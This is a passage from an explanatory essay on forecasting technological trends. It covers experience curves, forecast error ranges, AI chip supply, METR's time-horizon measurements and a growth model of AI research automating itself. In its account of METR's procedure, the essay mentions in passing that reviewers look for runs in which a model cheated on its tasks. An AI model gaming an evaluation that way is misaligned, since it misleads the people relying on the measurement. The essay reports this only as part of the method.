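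The difference between the two laws matters when production growth speeds up or slows down. If solar production began to double every two years, costs would fall by about 14 percent a year under Wright's law, but still by 10 percent under Moore's law. If annual production stopped growing, cumulative production would take longer and longer to double, so progress would slow under Wright's law. A saturated market can therefore produce an S-curve even if engineers have met no physical limit.

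Nagy and colleagues tested six such laws on 62 technologies, ranging from chemicals and computer hardware to beer. In a procedure called hindcasting, they fitted each law to the data available up to each past year, forecast later costs, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's close behind. A law that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. Extra parameters can cause this problem in any formula, which is another reason to distrust the double exponential.

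Forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. The two leading laws performed so similarly because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. Agreement between their forecasts is therefore weak evidence that either is right. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares their forecast errors directly and finds that in the vast majority of cases both laws missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

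Nagy and colleagues found that many technologies improve exponentially, including beer production and offshore gas pipelines, but much more slowly than computers. This contradicts Bill Gates, whom they quote as saying that exponential improvement is rare and that computers have spoiled everyone. An exponential curve alone therefore doesn't show that a technology will transform anything. That also depends on how fast the technology improves and what it is for.

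### Putting a range around the forecast

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong a forecast from Moore's law is likely to be. They again used hindcasting, on the 53 of 66 technologies whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Each forecast used only six years of data, and 6,391 of the forecasts extended up to twenty years ahead.

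Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. A conventional trend line treats a bad year as a temporary departure, after which the cost returns to the line. In a random walk the effect of a bad year is permanent, so the forecast starts from the latest value and the shocks accumulate. In its simplest version, the model gives this formula for the variance of the forecast error, measured in natural logarithms:

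variance = s²(t + t²/m)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, *t* is the number of years ahead, and *m* is the number of yearly changes from which the forecaster estimated the trend. The term s²t comes from future shocks. The term s²t²/m comes from error in the estimated trend. The average of *m* noisy changes has a variance of s²/m, and projecting it *t* years ahead multiplies that variance by t². The two terms are equal when *t* = *m*, meaning the forecast extends as many years ahead as the data go back.

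The formula applies equally to a quantity that grows. Take one that has doubled every two years, with *s* = 0.2 a year, 20 yearly changes of data and a forecast ten years ahead:

1. The central forecast is five doublings, or a 32-fold rise.
2. The variance is 0.2² × (10 + 10²/20) = 0.04 × 15 = 0.6.
3. The standard deviation is √0.6, or about 0.77.
4. Converted back from logarithms, that is a factor of e^0.77, or about 2.2.
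5. Dividing and multiplying 32 by this factor gives a range of about 15 to 69.

If the model is right, the outcome has roughly a two-in-three chance of falling between 15 and 69, and about a 95 percent chance of falling within two standard deviations, between 7 and 151.

The same uncertainty looks much smaller when expressed in time. A factor of 2.2 is little more than one doubling, so the 32-fold level should arrive within about two years of the ten-year mark. If the trend continues, this supports Kurzweil's habit of treating large errors in his estimate of the brain's computing power as unimportant. The uncertainty matters more to anyone whose plans depend on the level reached in a particular year, such as a company with loans to repay.

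Farmer and Lafond's results suggest that the range should be wider still. The simple formula doesn't account for the tendency of good and bad years to come in runs, and it understated the squared errors by about half. Their fuller formula widens the example's range to roughly 11 to 90. Faster-improving technologies also improved less steadily. Under their fitted relationship, a technology improving as fast as a two-year doubling would typically have an *s* of about 0.28, and the range then becomes 7 to 139. At horizons beyond eleven years, actual progress was slightly slower than forecast, although few technologies had records long enough to test this.

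The sample is more favorable to Moore's law than a full set of technologies would be. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and maize, but a forecaster at the start of each record could not have known which ones to drop. Of the 53 that remained, 39 are chemicals or metals, and much of the chemical data comes from a 1972 book, so it ends just before the oil shocks. Still, the main results held when the researchers removed various technologies from the data. Expert opinion, the usual alternative, can be much less accurate. For several decades, forecasts of nuclear power's cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. In a later forecasting tournament, simple extrapolation of trends also beat individual forecasters.

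### Trends that stopped and trends that carried on

In 1985 Intel's 386 processor ran at 16 megahertz, or 16 million cycles a second. By late 2004 the fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz, about 240 times as fast, so clock speed had doubled every 2.4 years. Another twenty years at that pace would have brought processors to about 1,200 gigahertz, but Intel's fastest desktop processor in 2024 reached 6.2 gigahertz.

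The error formula would not have led anyone to expect this. With *s* = 0.2 and 19 yearly changes of data, it gives a one-standard-deviation range of a factor of 3.6 either way after twenty years, but the forecast was too high by a factor of about 190. Farmer and Lafond's data include some trends that changed abruptly, and their measured errors include the effects. But the formula assumes a constant underlying rate, so it can't predict when the cause of the growth will stop working.

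Engineers knew the cause in this case. As transistors shrank, they needed less voltage, so makers could run them faster without producing more heat per square millimetre. In the early 2000s, leaking current made it hard to lower the voltage further, so a faster clock meant a hotter chip. Many chip engineers had expected this, but someone who looked only at the curve in 2001 would have seen its fastest growth. The number of transistors kept rising, and makers used the extra ones to put several processors on each chip, which mainly helps with work that can be divided up.

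Airliners stopped getting faster for a different reason. Higher speeds were physically possible but not worth paying for. The propeller-driven DC-3 of the 1930s cruised at roughly 300 kilometres an hour, and the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, at about 900. If speed had kept tripling every 22 years, airliners would now fly at around 27,000 kilometres an hour, nearly fast enough to orbit the earth. Instead, they fly about as fast as the 707. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned too much fuel and made too much noise for most airlines to want it.

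Other trends have outlasted many predictions of their end. Moore was prepared to defend his for only ten years. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and Nvidia's Blackwell AI chip of 2024 has 208 billion, an average of one doubling every two years for 53 years. In the 2000s, material costs pushed the price of solar panels up for several years. Nagy and colleagues report that industry experts called the rise a short-lived aberration. The experts were right, and by 2013 a watt of capacity cost 82 cents, compared with about $1,910 in 1956 at 2013 prices. During such an episode, no one can tell from the chart alone whether the trend has paused or ended.

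### A live case: the supply of AI chips

The supply of AI computing power poses this problem now. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023 (Juniewicz and You, 2026, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). It sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but this isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had begun to ship its new Rubin chips, but had recorded no sales of them by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026.

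A single surge followed by slower exponential growth fits the chip sales figures better than an S-curve does. The drop from sixfold to 2.5-fold growth a year looks like the bend of an S-curve because, in logarithms, growth roughly halved, from 1.79 to 0.92, as it does when a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling. But a logistic curve that began at the 2023 rate would then go from 50 percent of its ceiling to 86 percent within a year and 97 percent within two, and chip sales would have almost stopped growing by 2026. Instead they have grown 2.5-fold a year on average for more than two years. The surge also has an obvious cause, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 had just come out and Nvidia had a new chip, the H100, to sell.

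It is easy to choose a figure that supports either side:

| What Epoch AI measured | Period | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2023 | About 6× |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 | About 2.5× |
| Total computing power available | Since 2022 | About 3.3× |
| Total computing power | Latest year, reported November 2026 | 2.6× |
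| Capacity to run AI agents | Latest year, reported November 2026 | 4.6× |

Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3-fold growth, made early in 2026, covers the total stock of chips, while the 2.5-fold figure covers new additions over a different period, so the gap between them doesn't measure a slowdown. The last two rows, from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, describe the same year. An advocate can say that capacity grew 4.6-fold and a sceptic that it grew 2.6-fold, depending on whether they count raw calculations or the work that agents get out of them. Growth at the leading companies may also differ from the industry average. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 implies 2.5-fold yearly growth in its data centres' electrical power, down from threefold. With better chips, power growth of about that size would mean roughly fourfold growth in computing power.

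Before extending the trend, it helps to split it into its causes. If the total computing power of chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year, and each dollar buys 49 percent more computing power each year, then spending must be growing by about 68 percent a year. This is approximate because the two estimates cover slightly different periods. Chips have been improving for six decades, but spending is limited by the size of the economy. Suppose buyers now spend $500 billion a year on AI chips. At 68 percent growth, they would be spending more than the world's present annual output, roughly $120 trillion, within eleven years. Growth in spending therefore has to slow well before then, whatever happens to the technology.

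If quarterly chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year, they will multiply by 39 over the four years to the end of 2030. If the growth rate, measured in logarithms, halves once more, to about 1.6-fold a year, they will multiply by about six. If spending stopped growing, better chips alone would multiply sales by five. All three forecasts are consistent with the data so far.

The same sensitivity appears in longer projections. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly trends: 1.5-fold from hardware, 2.5-fold from investment and threefold from more efficient algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten, and ten years of tenfold growth give a factor of ten billion. If investment stops growing, they estimate that computing costs for a fixed task would fall at least fourfold a year, or about a million-fold over the decade. One assumption about spending accounts for the 10,000-fold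 difference. They acknowledge this and warn that uncertainty about each trend compounds in the product. Even a million-fold fall in cost would be extraordinary, so their conclusion that today's AI abilities will become cheap would hold if growth fell well short of their main projection. But a curve of computing power can't show whether more computing will also produce new abilities at the same pace.

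### Signs that the cause of growth is running out

As the logistic table shows, a slowdown becomes visible in the curve only late, so it helps to watch what drives the growth. Rising effort is usually the easiest sign to find. A trend that continues only because people put more money or labour into it each year will last only as long as those inputs can grow. For AI chips, spending accounts for more than half of the growth, measured in logarithms.

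A quantity that keeps doubling can soon reach a known limit even if it is now only a small fraction of that limit. Five doublings raise it from 3 percent of the limit to 96 percent, and at the pace of AI chip sales they would take less than four years.

Measures that used to move together may also diverge. In the early 2000s, transistors kept shrinking but their voltage stopped falling, and clock speeds stalled soon afterwards. Anyone following only the transistor count would have missed the change. A comparable sign in AI would be computing power that kept growing while test scores or revenue stopped rising with it.

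Sometimes a trend survives because its supporters change its definition. The doubling time in Moore's law went from one year to eighteen months and then to two years. Nvidia's Blackwell fits the two-year line closely, but it consists of two pieces of silicon joined together and sold as one chip. Neither change is dishonest, and customers may not care how many pieces they buy. But a trend is weaker evidence if it holds only under a new definition.

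Kurzweil's argument that a new technology will take over when the current one reaches its limits is stronger if customers can already buy the successor. The transistor was invented in 1947, when vacuum-tube computers still had years of improvement ahead, and it was on sale well before they reached their limits. If a replacement exists only in laboratories, there is little reason to expect it to take over in time.

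A forecaster can account for these signs by estimating the probability that the trend breaks. In the earlier example, a two-year doubling had a 50 percent chance of producing at least a 32-fold rise in ten years and an 84 percent chance of at least a 15-fold rise. Suppose the forecaster judges from the signs that there is a 20 percent chance that growth stops after five years, at about sixfold. The two chances then fall to about 40 and 67 percent. For AI chip sales up to 2030, the chance of a marked slowdown seems well above 20 percent, because so much of the growth depends on spending. A complete stop is much less likely, since better chips are already on their way to customers.

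## The most cited AI curve: METR's time horizons

Chip sales measure an input to AI, so people who want to show how fast its abilities are growing usually cite a chart from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. The chart plots each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a given probability, usually 50 percent. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. The seven-month doubling that O'Neill and colleagues projected to a thousandfold gain comes from this chart.

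Hours are easier to grasp than points on a test, but they are also easy to misread. A two-hour horizon describes only the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long the model works on its own. The model typically finishes those tasks several times faster than a person would.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

The version of the test that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds, and the longest about 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

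1. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of two hours and eight hours give four hours.
2. Each model gets the same instructions and usually six attempts at each task. A program scores every attempt as a success or a failure, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated.
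3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts each model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The task lengths at which this curve crosses 50 and 80 percent are the model's 50 percent and 80 percent horizons.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that METR had no usable human times for 29 percent of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

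The curve in the third step has this formula, where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50 percent horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

It describes one model at one moment, and has nothing to do with whether progress over time follows an S-curve. Setting the chance to 80 percent gives a horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β), as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows. In the original report, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found 80 percent horizons roughly five times shorter than 50 percent ones, which corresponds to a *β* of about 0.86. A model with a one-hour horizon would then perform like this:

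| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 5 hours | 20% |
| 16 hours | 8% |

These chances are averages over many tasks, and few individual tasks behave like a coin toss. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 83 percent of the sets of repeated attempts in the full data had the same outcome every time, compared with about 60 percent if the attempts were independent. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than a 50 percent success rate would suggest.

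### The readings so far

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. They found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and predicted that within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The long-run trend stayed the same, but the recent trend became steeper:

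| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Most of the change in the trend came from the choice of tasks. The estimate for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, which made the trend steeper. For models from before 2023, the new trend reuses the old estimates. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the two versions measure slightly different things. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in how it had fitted the curves.

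By then METR was running out of tasks that the models failed, and it needs plenty of them to find the task length at which a model fails half the time. It estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because the suite has few very long tasks and their human times are often guesses. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

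Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November, adding much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons keep doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates. The step from 16 hours to a 40-hour week is 1.3 doublings, but it adds little evidence about the pace because 40 hours lies inside the interval for Mythos Preview.

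A longer period is more informative. On the January tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of one hour. Mythos Preview has a horizon of 16 hours, which is four doublings more, and METR published that measurement less than 15 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release. At the seven-month pace, four doublings would have taken 28 months. The recent acceleration therefore looks real, although its size depends on the tasks and the starting date.

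### Extending the line to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year. A time horizon of 16 hours must double 3.4 times to reach that length, which takes about 24 months if it doubles every seven months and 15 months if it doubles every 4.3 months (the 131 days in the table above). The next table repeats the calculation for both ends of Mythos Preview's interval and for the November reading.

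| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | At 7 months each | At 4.3 months | At 3.6 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 30 months | 18 months | 15 months |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 24 months | 15 months | 12 months |
| 40 hours | 2.1 | 14 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| 55 hours | 1.6 | 11 months | 7 months | 6 months |

The interval for Mythos Preview spans 2.7 doublings, almost as many as separate its central estimate from a working month. A forecaster starting in May 2026 could have defended any date from November 2026 to November 2028 for reaching a working-month horizon. The November reading puts that date between summer 2027 and early 2028, if the week-long estimate is right and the trend continues. The 2025 report's 50-minute horizon and seven-month doubling time imply the second half of 2029, which is later than all of these dates.

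The date also depends on the reliability required. If the curve keeps its shape, a model with a 167-hour horizon at 50 percent reliability would have a horizon of about 33 hours at 80 percent. Reaching a one-month horizon at 80 percent would take another 2.3 doublings, or 8 months at the fastest pace in the table and 16 at the slowest.

### Criticisms of the measurement

Only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the January suite had measured human times. METR replied that the intervals were still very wide and that it was working on adding long tasks. The November update has more long tasks, but not many more measured human times.

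Errors in human times matter much more for the horizons than for the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for this uncertainty. An error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 up or down, and counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles, and on a logarithmic plot the line moves up without getting steeper. But an error that grew with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR's best programmers mainly attempted the hardest tasks, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, and real progress would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has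 asked METR for the data to test this.

The most common objection is that the tasks don't resemble real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the test partly for this reason and partly because people share the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers. METR largely agrees about the tasks. It says most jobs consist of messier work, involving other people and goals that a program can't score, and that models do worse on messier tasks. Models also do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Someone new to a project takes longer on a task than the person who runs the project, so METR compares an eight-hour task to a day's work by a new hire or an outside contractor.

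Tests that a program can score also favour the models because of how they are trained. Developers train models for coding and mathematics by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a program can tell which attempts succeeded. METR's original tasks therefore come from the kind of work on which training is most effective. In November METR added tasks that require judgment. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at tasks that require judgment too, since Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" in designing evaluations and the models of a year earlier were "clearly below" it, but two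 grades a year apart aren't enough to calculate a doubling time.

Ramez Naam, an author and investor, tries to measure the gap between tests and work in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He uses figures OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies. As Faisal reports them, the 80 percent horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Naam's estimates for the same models, based on METR's trend, were 33 and 41 times as long. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons at work grew as fast as horizons on tests, work would lag by 18 months with a doubling time of 3.6 months, and by about three years with a doubling time of seven months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies, so the lag may be growing.

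These ratios probably overstate the gap. Employees know their projects, so a task that takes one of them 16 minutes could take METR's contractors much longer. Some of the tasks they set may also be impossible. Suppose 15 percent are. To succeed at 80 percent of all tasks, a model then has to succeed at 94 percent of the possible ones. With the *β* used above, its 94 percent horizon is one twenty-fifth of its 50 percent horizon, while its 80 percent horizon is one fifth. The impossible tasks would therefore make the measured 80 percent horizon one fifth as long as it would otherwise be. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic, which has not released comparable data, is far ahead. Still, removing a factor of 33 would take several such corrections, and OpenAI itself reported in November that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

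Some critics would prefer a higher reliability than 50 percent, since few employers would accept work that fails half the time. METR answers that the 80 percent horizon has followed a very similar trend, and that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take many more tasks, all very short. They would have to be short because, for a model with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours, the formula gives a 99 percent horizon of less than five minutes. The similar trends support using the chart to judge the pace of progress, but an employer deciding which work to give a model needs the horizon at a higher reliability.

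The method also depends on longer tasks being harder for AI. That holds for METR's software tasks, but when METR tried the method on questions about videos, human time barely predicted success. Nguyen and Fithian cite similar results from Mertens and colleagues for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Horizons are unstable when task length only weakly predicts success, which means *β* is low. If an improvement doubles a model's odds of success on every task, its horizon grows 2.2-fold with a *β* of 0.86 but 32-fold with a *β* of 0.2. For work with a low *β*, a horizon in hours means very little, however smooth the trend looks. METR reports similar exponential trends in several other domains, at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

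### An S-curve through the same points

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argues that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. The three University of Pennsylvania researchers fitted an S-curve to the data for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth per month starts to shrink, was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out.

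On the tasks METR used at the time, OpenAI's o3 scored 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 scored 109 minutes in July. The fitted ceiling is twice the level at the inflection point, so it must have been roughly three and a half hours. In December 2025 METR had already published a reading of almost five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, although the interval was wide enough to include the ceiling. Later models exceeded the ceiling. Even if it rises by 55 percent, as GPT-5's reading did in the January revision, it is about five and a half hours, while the low end of Mythos Preview's interval is 8.5 hours.

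The fit went wrong partly because it minimized squared errors in the horizons rather than in their logarithms. A 10 percent error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173-minute horizon then counts ten times as much as a 100 percent error on the first GPT-4's 5.4-minute horizon. The last few models therefore largely determined the curve, and over a few months almost any growth looks like a straight line. METR fits its trend to the logarithms, so that equal percentage errors count equally.

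Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which later data have tested less severely. It treats an AI model's horizon as its basic ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning, the training that teaches it to work through a problem before answering. Each factor follows its own S-curve, with an inflection point in November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens. The week-long horizon measured in November, with its doubling time of 3.6 months, counts against a plateau, but the measurement comes only a few months after the two forecasts diverge and uses tasks whose times are mostly estimated.

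The paper aims to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and it calls for testing the models against later data. It also allows that a new breakthrough could keep growth going, which makes its second forecast conditional. A reader can't score that forecast without deciding what counts as a breakthrough. METR replies to such fits that growth shows no sign of slowing and that early data can't locate a ceiling. Both points are correct, but they don't rule out a ceiling beyond the range that METR can now measure.

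### Hours or points

The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian published their reanalysis in October 2026. They used the same 228 tasks and 26 AI models, but estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, rather than assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. The result was close to METR's assumption, except that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method predicted results on held-back groups of tasks better than the standard method did, on all 12 measures they tried. The horizons that changed most were those of six models in the 2-to-15-minute range, roughly the GPT-4 generation.

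They do not dispute the exponential trend, and the two methods nearly agree for the strongest models. But they warn about longer tasks, because nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily with length beyond 30 hours. If week-long and month-long tasks are about equally hard for AI, a model could progress from one to the other very quickly. If month-long tasks are much harder, the chart could flatten even while models kept improving as fast as before.

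Their method also gives each model a unitless ability score, estimated from which tasks it solves and how hard those tasks are for other models. After rescaling, these scores matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly. The chart is therefore a good measure of general ability at software tasks, even where its labels in minutes are misleading. The match also shows that whether progress looks exponential depends on the unit, because a steady gain in ability score corresponds to repeated doubling of the time horizon.

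The Epoch Capabilities Index uses points of this kind. It combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, estimating how able each model is and how hard each benchmark is. Epoch AI can add new benchmarks as old ones become too easy, so the index covers more kinds of task than METR's suite and doesn't depend on timing people. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous high, which equals about four months of the trend. But no one can say what a 14-point gain allows a model to do. Analysts sometimes convert the index into METR's hours, as Naam did, but the result has the weaknesses of both scales, plus an error from the conversion.

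### A forecast the chart can support

The chart is good evidence that by the end of 2028 some AI system will have a 50 percent horizon of at least 167 hours on self-contained software tasks that a program can check. Reaching that level from the November reading would take 2.1 doublings in 25 months. Even if doubling slowed to once a year, the horizon would get there in time, so a probability of about 85 percent seems reasonable. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether progress will stop abruptly, developers will stop releasing new systems, or the November reading was far too high.

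A claim that AI will do a month of an employee's work by then needs other evidence, from tasks inside companies and from work whose quality people have to judge. Early figures of this kind, from OpenAI and Google, suggest a later date. The chart also doesn't cover robots, clinical trials or building sites, which matter for whether the US economy could grow 10 percent a year.

Even the narrow forecast may be hard to settle. Timing four people on one month-long (167-hour) task takes 668 hours of skilled work, and doing this for thirty tasks would take one person about ten years of full-time work. Anyone who bets on the 167-hour mark should agree beforehand whether estimated human times will count.

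## Whether AI research will speed itself up

METR's chart points to month-long software tasks before the end of 2028, and much of AI research consists of software tasks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a better than 60 percent chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). If that successor trains a better one, and so on, progress could become faster than exponential. The argument is Good's, but economists and AI researchers have since given it a growth model with numbers in it. It has five premises:

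1. AI systems take over most or all of the work of AI research.
2. That work improves software, so that models need less computing power for the same tasks or can do new ones.
3. Better software lets the same chips run more automated researchers, or abler ones.
4. Each round of improvement adds more research capacity than the next round needs.
5. Nothing else that research depends on, such as experiments or data, holds it back.

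The first premise is quickly becoming true at some companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic showing that the share of research and development work AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Its authors include employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as academics who have warned about AI for years, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. For the third premise, the paper estimates that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Most of the dispute is about the last two premises.

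### The returns condition

The fourth premise depends on the returns to research effort, called *r*. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. But ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. If *r* is 1, the work doubles along with the workforce, so each doubling takes the same time and growth stays exponential. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 1.8 times as much work as the last but 11 percent less time, and growth becomes hyperbolic. If *r* is 0.83, each doubling takes 2.3 times as much work and 15 percent more time, and progress slows.

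Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists his own estimate alongside published ones by Erdil and co-authors (chess), Davidson and Houlden (the first for computer vision), and Ho and Whitfill (the other two). The last two columns here apply the calculation above to each central estimate.

| Basis of the estimate | *r* | Range | Next doubling of efficiency takes | If the first takes a year, formula reaches infinity after |
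| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 15% longer | Never |
| Language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 4% less time | 23 years |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 11% less time | 9 years |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 13% less time | 7.5 years |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 28% less time | 3.6 years |

Only one of these ranges lies wholly above 1. Eth and Davidson, who gave no central figure, put *r* between 1 and 4. The calculation also assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work. If they duplicate one another's efforts, progress speeds up or fades more gradually.

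Tadepalli calculates *r* by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff, both in natural logarithms. Staff at leading laboratories grew at 0.86 a year, or about 2.4-fold. His preferred measure of efficiency is the computing power a model needs to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, which fell at a rate of 1.17 a year. That alone would give an *r* of 1.36. Because this estimate comes from a few models over a short period, he pools it with three estimates of training efficiency, which lowers the rate to 0.92 and *r* to 1.07. Pooling therefore lowers *r* by 0.29, which is more than the distance between 1.07 and the threshold.

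Tadepalli adds a second condition. Efficiency gains increase the number of automated researchers, but these can do only the tasks within AI's ability, so the share of work left to people must also shrink fast enough. When he drew his inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose and on the model being right. The draws are more useful for showing what to measure, such as the speed of efficiency progress. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

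Chan and colleagues calculate from Ho and Whitfill's figures that, if *r* stays at those levels and nothing else gets in the way, full automation would make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The simple model used here reaches that speed so soon only if the first doubling takes two to six months. The starting pace, which is no better known than *r*, matters just as much.

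### What could hold the loop back

Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and experiments need chips. If computing power is scarce, a million automated researchers may spend most of their time waiting for it. Thomas Kwa of METR cites a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research equals the speedup of labour to the power 0.55 times the growth in computing power to the power 0.45 (Kwa (2026) also puts that growth at threefold a year). This changes *r* considerably, because Tadepalli's method credits all past progress to staff:

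1. Research inputs grew at 0.55 × 0.86 + 0.45 × 1.10, or about 0.97 a year.
2. Efficiency therefore doubled 0.92/0.97, or 0.95 times for each doubling of inputs.
3. With computing power fixed, only the labour part can grow, so *r* is 0.95 × 0.55, or about 0.5.

On those numbers the loop fades, but the numbers are uncertain, and Greenblatt's formula may not describe what happens when a laboratory adds millions of automated researchers. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. They report that an explosion looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they must. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and automated researchers might find better ways to do so. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments altogether, so his 49 percent favours an explosion more than it appears to.

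Some steps take time no matter how many researchers there are. Training a leading model can take three months or more, so if each generation had to wait for a full run, there would be at most four a year. Developers can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training, or by training more efficiently. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much these methods can help. Data may also run short in fields such as biology, where feedback comes from slow laboratory work, but this is less of a problem for AI research because agents can test a change to a program immediately.

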